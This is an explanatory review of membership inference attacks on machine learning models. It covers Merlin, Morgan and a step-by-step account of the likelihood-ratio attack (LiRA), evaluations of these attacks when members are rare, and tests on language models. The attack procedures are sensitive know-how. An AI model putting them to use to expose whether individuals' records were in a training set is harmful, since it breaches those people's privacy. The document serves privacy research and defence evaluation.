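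PPV was much lower when non-members outnumbered members. The highest PPV of any attack on any data set was about 48% at γ = 2 and 17% at γ = 10, against base rates of 33% and 9%. If Morgan had kept the error rates that gave it a PPV of 95.0% in the balanced pool, it would have reached about 90% and 66%. Success at ε = 10 in a balanced pool is therefore a poor guide to the risk when members are outnumbered even two to one.

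Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that the private models are not vulnerable to their attacks when γ is above 1, although a PPV of 17% is still nearly twice the base rate. The formal guarantee doesn't explain the protection at large privacy budgets, because at ε = 10 and γ = 10 it would allow a PPV of over 99.9%. A better attack might therefore succeed.

### Exposing a few people with near certainty

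Merlin and Morgan rely on overfitting, and all of the unprotected models were heavily overfitted. Jayaraman and colleagues tuned the models for accuracy on new records, not to make them overfit, but they trained on only 10,000 records, partly to leave enough non-members for the larger pools. A company with 300,000 shoppers' records would normally train on many more of them, and its model would probably overfit less. The CIFAR-100 models are even less representative of models that people would use, since they misclassified about 82% of new pictures.

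Morgan also finds very few members. On Purchase-100X it exposed about 11 of 10,000 in the balanced pool and 8 at γ = 10. Its advantage was 0.1 percentage points, so anyone judging attacks by advantage would dismiss it. Jayaraman and colleagues, however, are most concerned about cases where an attacker can identify members with very high confidence in a pool of mostly non-members. An attacker who is nearly certain that ten patients are members can act on that knowledge, even if the attack misses the other 9,990.

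This answer is convincing for an attacker who searches a whole pool for anyone to expose. That attacker needs a full record for every candidate and up to 11 million queries for the pool at γ = 10, though checking the loss first would rule out many candidates after one query. Morgan is much less useful to someone interested in one particular person, such as an employer with a single applicant's medical file. At the rates on Purchase-100X, Morgan has only about a one in a thousand chance of flagging the file if the applicant is a member. If it doesn't flag the file, the employer learns almost nothing.

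## Have the paper's claims held up in later tests?

A much stronger attack appeared within a year of the paper's publication, and the paper's Merlin attack did badly in the comparison published with it. The paper's recommendation to test attacks on pools where members are rare has held up better, and other researchers have since tested the stronger attack on such pools.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

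The loss attack uses one cut-off for every record, although some records are easy for any model and others are hard. Carlini and colleagues instead ask how models behave on one particular record when they have trained on it and when they haven't. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, has four steps:

1. Train many shadow models (256 in most of their tests) on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
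2. Note each shadow model's confidence c in the record's correct class, and convert it to the score log(c / (1 − c)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one Gaussian curve to the scores of the models that trained on the record and another to the scores of those that didn't.
4. Query the target model and divide the height of the first curve at its score by the height of the second. Flag the record as a member if this ratio is above a threshold.

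Suppose models trained without the record are typically 88% confident and models trained with it are typically 99.3% confident. These confidences give scores of about 2 and 5, and suppose each group's scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model is 99.3% confident, the ratio is about 90, so the odds of membership become 90 times higher if the curves are accurate. With a hundred non-members per member, the probability of membership rises from 1% to 47%. An easy record that every model classifies with 99.3% confidence gets a ratio of about 1, however low its loss.

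Merlin is also meant to correct for easy records, but it compares a record with its noisy neighbours inside a single model. This takes far less computation because Merlin needs only one practice model. In a later study, training 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 took 29 hours, while training one took seven minutes.

### Merlin against LiRA

Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA and Merlin on image models that generalised much better than those in the 2021 paper. Their CIFAR-100 models classified 60% of new pictures correctly, compared with 18% in 2021. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. Merlin found 0.0% on both, compared with the 0.1% expected from flagging pictures at random, even with 100 queries per picture and a carefully chosen noise level.

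Merlin's average performance was respectable, with a balanced accuracy of 59.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.9% on CIFAR-100, about the same as the loss attack. This reverses the 2021 result on shopping records, where Merlin was poor on average and good at strict thresholds. Less overfitting can't fully explain the change, because the new CIFAR-100 models were 40 percentage points more accurate on their training pictures than on new ones, a wider gap than on the Reuters articles where Merlin had done best. Merlin had already been weak on CIFAR-100 in 2021, so it may be poorly suited to pictures.

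Another of their experiments suggests that Merlin is held back by not comparing each picture against its own shadow models. On CIFAR-10, rescaling the loss and querying the model on several altered copies of a picture raised the loss attack's true positive rate only from 0.0% to 0.1%. When the attack also made this comparison, the extra queries raised the rate from 5.6% to 8.4%. The altered copies were mirrored or shifted, like the pictures the model had trained on, and did not have random noise added.

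In their comparison, Carlini and colleagues name Merlin but not Morgan, the more precise attack. Morgan would score very low on their main measure anyway, because it found only 0.11% of the members on Purchase-100X, at a false positive rate of about 0.002%. Carlini and colleagues also consider the Purchase and Texas records, on which the 2021 attacks did well, too simple to be informative, and compare older attacks with LiRA on them only in graphs. LiRA found 4.1% of the members on Purchase and 33.2% on Texas at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Merlin found 4.2% on a different version of the Purchase data, but at a false positive rate of 1%.

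### LiRA when members are rare

Carlini and colleagues set LiRA's thresholds using the target model's own members and non-members. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, removed this advantage and reported PPV at priors of 10% and 1%, citing the 2021 paper for the measure. They trained 256 models per setting, used each as the target once, and set its threshold to the median of the thresholds that suited the other 255.

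They also trained some models with measures against overfitting, including extra alterations of the training pictures and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Some models also used transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on a large public picture collection. The table shows Jebreel and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with thresholds meant to allow a false positive rate of 0.001%. The standard version of LiRA estimates the spread of scores separately for each record, and the fixed-variance version uses one estimate for all records. The figures after ± are standard deviations across target models.

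| Training | Accuracy on new pictures | LiRA version | Members found | PPV at p = 10% | PPV at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | Standard | 3.99% | 99.5 ± 0.7% | 94.7 ± 6.1% |
| As in the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | Fixed variance | 2.91% | 99.3 ± 0.9% | 93.1 ± 8.0% |
| Measures against overfitting | 94.1% | Standard | 0.22% | 90.9 ± 12.2% | 66.5 ± 34.9% |
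| Measures against overfitting | 94.1% | Fixed variance | 0.64% | 96.7 ± 6.5% | 80.1 ± 21.5% |
| The same plus transfer learning | 97.0% | Standard | 0.08% | 70.8 ± 30.4% | 49.1 ± 44.9% |
| The same plus transfer learning | 97.0% | Fixed variance | 0.08% | 83.5 ± 18.4% | 59.3 ± 42.0% |

Overfitted models remained vulnerable even when only 1% of the candidates were members. On models trained against overfitting, LiRA found far fewer members and made more mistakes. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated the attack. But they focus on the standard version, and an attacker would choose the fixed-variance one, which was right four times in five on these models at p = 1%. Even the 49.1% in the last pair of rows is about fifty times the base rate.

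The large standard deviations come partly from the size of the test. Each model had about 25,000 non-members, and Jebreel and colleagues calculated PPV at lower priors with the formula, whereas the 2021 paper added non-members. If an attack flags 50 members and no non-members, its calculated PPV is 100% at any prior. One false alarm lowers it to about 34% at p = 1%.

Some of the variation may come from a bad failure on one target model. With measures against overfitting, the standard version's false positive rate averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. One target out of 256 with a rate of about 7.5% would account for nearly all of both figures. If the flags from all 256 targets are combined, only about 43% are correct at p = 10%, compared with the 90.9% average. An attacker would probably notice such a failure, though, because the attack would suddenly flag thousands of candidates.

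With a looser threshold that allowed a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 10.2% of the training-set members for the overfitted CIFAR-10 models. But if 1% of the tested records were members (p = 1%), only 51% of the records it flagged would be members. For the models trained with transfer learning, 5% of the flagged records would be members.

The shopping records allow a rough comparison between LiRA and Morgan. On a model that was 95% accurate on new records, LiRA found 0.52% of the members, with a PPV of 98.8% at p = 10%. Morgan found about 0.08% with a similar PPV at nearly the same prior, on a model that was only 71% accurate. The data sets and training sizes differed, but LiRA evidently exposes more people than Morgan does, even on a better model, though it needs many more shadow models.

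Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which models are safe. The overfitted CIFAR-10 models were only six percentage points less accurate on new pictures than on training pictures, but their average loss was 71 times higher on the new ones. The measures against overfitting cut this ratio to 1.9. Across 41 configurations, LiRA succeeded more often where the ratio was higher. This helps explain why Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA exposed a hundred times as many members in some models as in others with the same accuracy gap. The measures sometimes reduced accuracy on new records, by about one percentage point on CIFAR-100 and nearly two on the shopping records when the models didn't use transfer learning.

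### Whether the same records are exposed each time

To protect the most exposed people, a developer needs to know whether an attack would identify the same people after the model is retrained. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random choices. They counted a picture as flagged in a run if LiRA identified it as training data in at least one of the 128 models that had trained on it. At the strictest threshold, LiRA flagged 4,833 pictures in at least one run and 367 of those (7.6%) in all 12.

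That percentage makes the results look less stable than they are, because each extra run can only increase the number of pictures flagged at least once and reduce the number flagged every time. Judging by the overlaps between pairs of runs, a single run flagged about 1,550 of the 50,000 pictures, and nearly a quarter of those were flagged in all 12 runs. If each run had picked its 1,550 at random, almost certainly no picture would have been flagged in all 12.

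LiRA's ranking of the pictures varied less between runs than its yes-or-no answers. Two runs shared on average 330 of their 500 highest-ranked pictures, and most of those that dropped out fell just below the cut-off. Jebreel and colleagues therefore recommend using LiRA to rank records by risk, and advise against relying on the records flagged in a single run. They also acknowledge that a released model isn't safe just because results vary across retrained models. An attacker targets only the released model, which can expose a person even if another training run might not have.

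### The dispute over how serious the threat is

Three of the same researchers draw a stronger conclusion elsewhere. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, call these attacks weak threats under realistic conditions and advise most developers not to sacrifice accuracy for differential privacy. They require an attack to reveal something sensitive and to meet four further conditions:

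- The target model's accuracy on training records is at most 10 percentage points above its accuracy on new ones.
- The model is nearly as accurate as the best available.
- The attack's PPV is at least 95% at p = 10%.
- The attack is affordable.

They reviewed 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and data set, and no combination met all four.

A later review gives the 2021 paper a mixed rating. It counts the attack as reliable on Purchase-100X and CIFAR-100 but considers all four target models too overfitted, with training accuracy 16 to 47 percentage points above test accuracy. It rates the attack's computing requirements as moderate and LiRA's as high.

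The CIFAR-100 rating is too generous, since Morgan flagged only about two pictures per run there. The rating assumes that a PPV of 100% in a balanced pool stays at 100% whatever the prior. The 2021 results on Reuters articles contradict this, since Morgan's PPV was 100% in the balanced pool but 93.0% at γ = 10. Seeing no false alarms among 10,000 non-members doesn't mean the false positive rate is zero.

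A bigger problem is that two of the four conditions apply to the experiments rather than the attacks. An attack fails them if its inventors tested it on an overfitted or outdated model, even if it would work on a better one. For 24 of the 61 combinations, the published papers didn't give enough information to tell whether the model was overfitted. The review shows that the evidence for a threat to good models is thin, but it doesn't establish that the threat is small.

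The review also argues that an attacker can be sure of someone's confidential details only if the training data cover a whole population, in which case everyone is known to be a member and there is nothing to infer. This argument works for a census, but less well when membership is itself the secret, as in the epidemic example, because a training set can cover every patient without covering the whole city. The review acknowledges that membership in an addiction treatment programme, say, can be sensitive in itself, but argues that people can deny the inference unless its precision is near-perfect. Such deniability might help in court but would do little for a job applicant whose prospective employer needs only a strong suspicion.

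Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at the least protected records. They trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training pictures, and measured LiRA's success on every picture separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of all members, but it identified the most exposed picture as a member in 99.9% of the models trained on it. At those rates, a flag on that picture would be right 91% of the time even if the prior probability of membership were 1%. The most exposed pictures tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

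Aerni and colleagues then tested five defences that offer no formal privacy guarantee. They planted 500 mislabelled or otherwise unusual pictures to stand in for the most exposed records, and adapted the attack to each defence. They found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage about tenfold. Training with differential privacy's clipping and noise protected the planted pictures better than any of the five defences at similar accuracy, even though the noise was too weak for a meaningful guarantee.

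In the 2021 paper, attacks did much worse on models trained with noise than the formal limits allowed. This result held up against LiRA, a stronger attack. Carlini and colleagues found that a little noise reduced LiRA to chance on CIFAR-10, even though ε was above 5,000. Their noisy models were at most 77% accurate, but Aerni and colleagues later reached at least 88% with better training methods.

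The two camps measure different things. The PPVs of Jebreel and colleagues describe an attacker who searches a pool with one threshold for everyone, while those of the worst-case tests describe the risk to the most exposed person. Testing the most exposed records, each with its own threshold, on models trained with the measures that Jebreel and colleagues recommend would settle more of the dispute. Their repeated runs come closest to this. Across all 12 runs, no picture was correctly flagged in at least half of the models trained on it without also raising a false alarm in at least one of the others. That suggests the measures help even the most exposed records, but the attack used one threshold for all records, so it may have missed some of the risk.

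### Language models

Evans later co-authored *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), which tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In most settings, the attacks did barely better than chance. He and his colleagues also warned that members and non-members must come from the same distribution. Many tests had used texts from before a model's training cut-off as members and later texts as non-members, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer topics.

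The attacks in that study didn't include anything like a full LiRA, which requires training many language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and using 128 to calibrate each attack. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. In typical training, where a model sees each text once, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Larger models weren't consistently more vulnerable. When a small model saw half as many texts twice each, its AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Weak attacks therefore partly explain the earlier failures, but a strong attack still revealed little about text seen once.

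Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to how developers train a real model. They repeated the 50-billion-token second stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of new documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair into the training data, chosen by coin flip. The institute's original run was an almost perfect comparison because it used the same data in the same order, without the insertions.

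Without a comparison model, attacks on documents seen once had AUCs within 0.07 of chance, which supports the 2024 finding. With the original run as the comparison model, the AUC was 0.77, but at a false positive rate of 1% the basic attack found only 3.8% of the members. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and separate thresholds for each type of source raised it to 31.4%. With a hundred non-members per member, those rates give PPVs of about 4%, 8% and 24%. No real attacker would have such a close comparison model, although a model trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well.

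The experiment also shows that an attacker can easily mistake the effect of a text's topic for evidence of membership. After training, the model predicted scientific papers better, even those that had never been inserted into its training data. This improvement was larger than the additional gain from inserting a particular paper. An attacker who compared scientific papers with other kinds of text would therefore flag many non-members.

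The attack worked better on repeated documents and on collections of documents. It began to find most members at the 1% false positive rate for papers that appeared between four and eight times in training. For documents seen once, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the collection had been used, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A publisher could therefore have a good case that a developer trained on its archive, even though the attack reveals little about any one article. Banaei and colleagues tested a model with one billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 are far larger, so their figures could be quite different.
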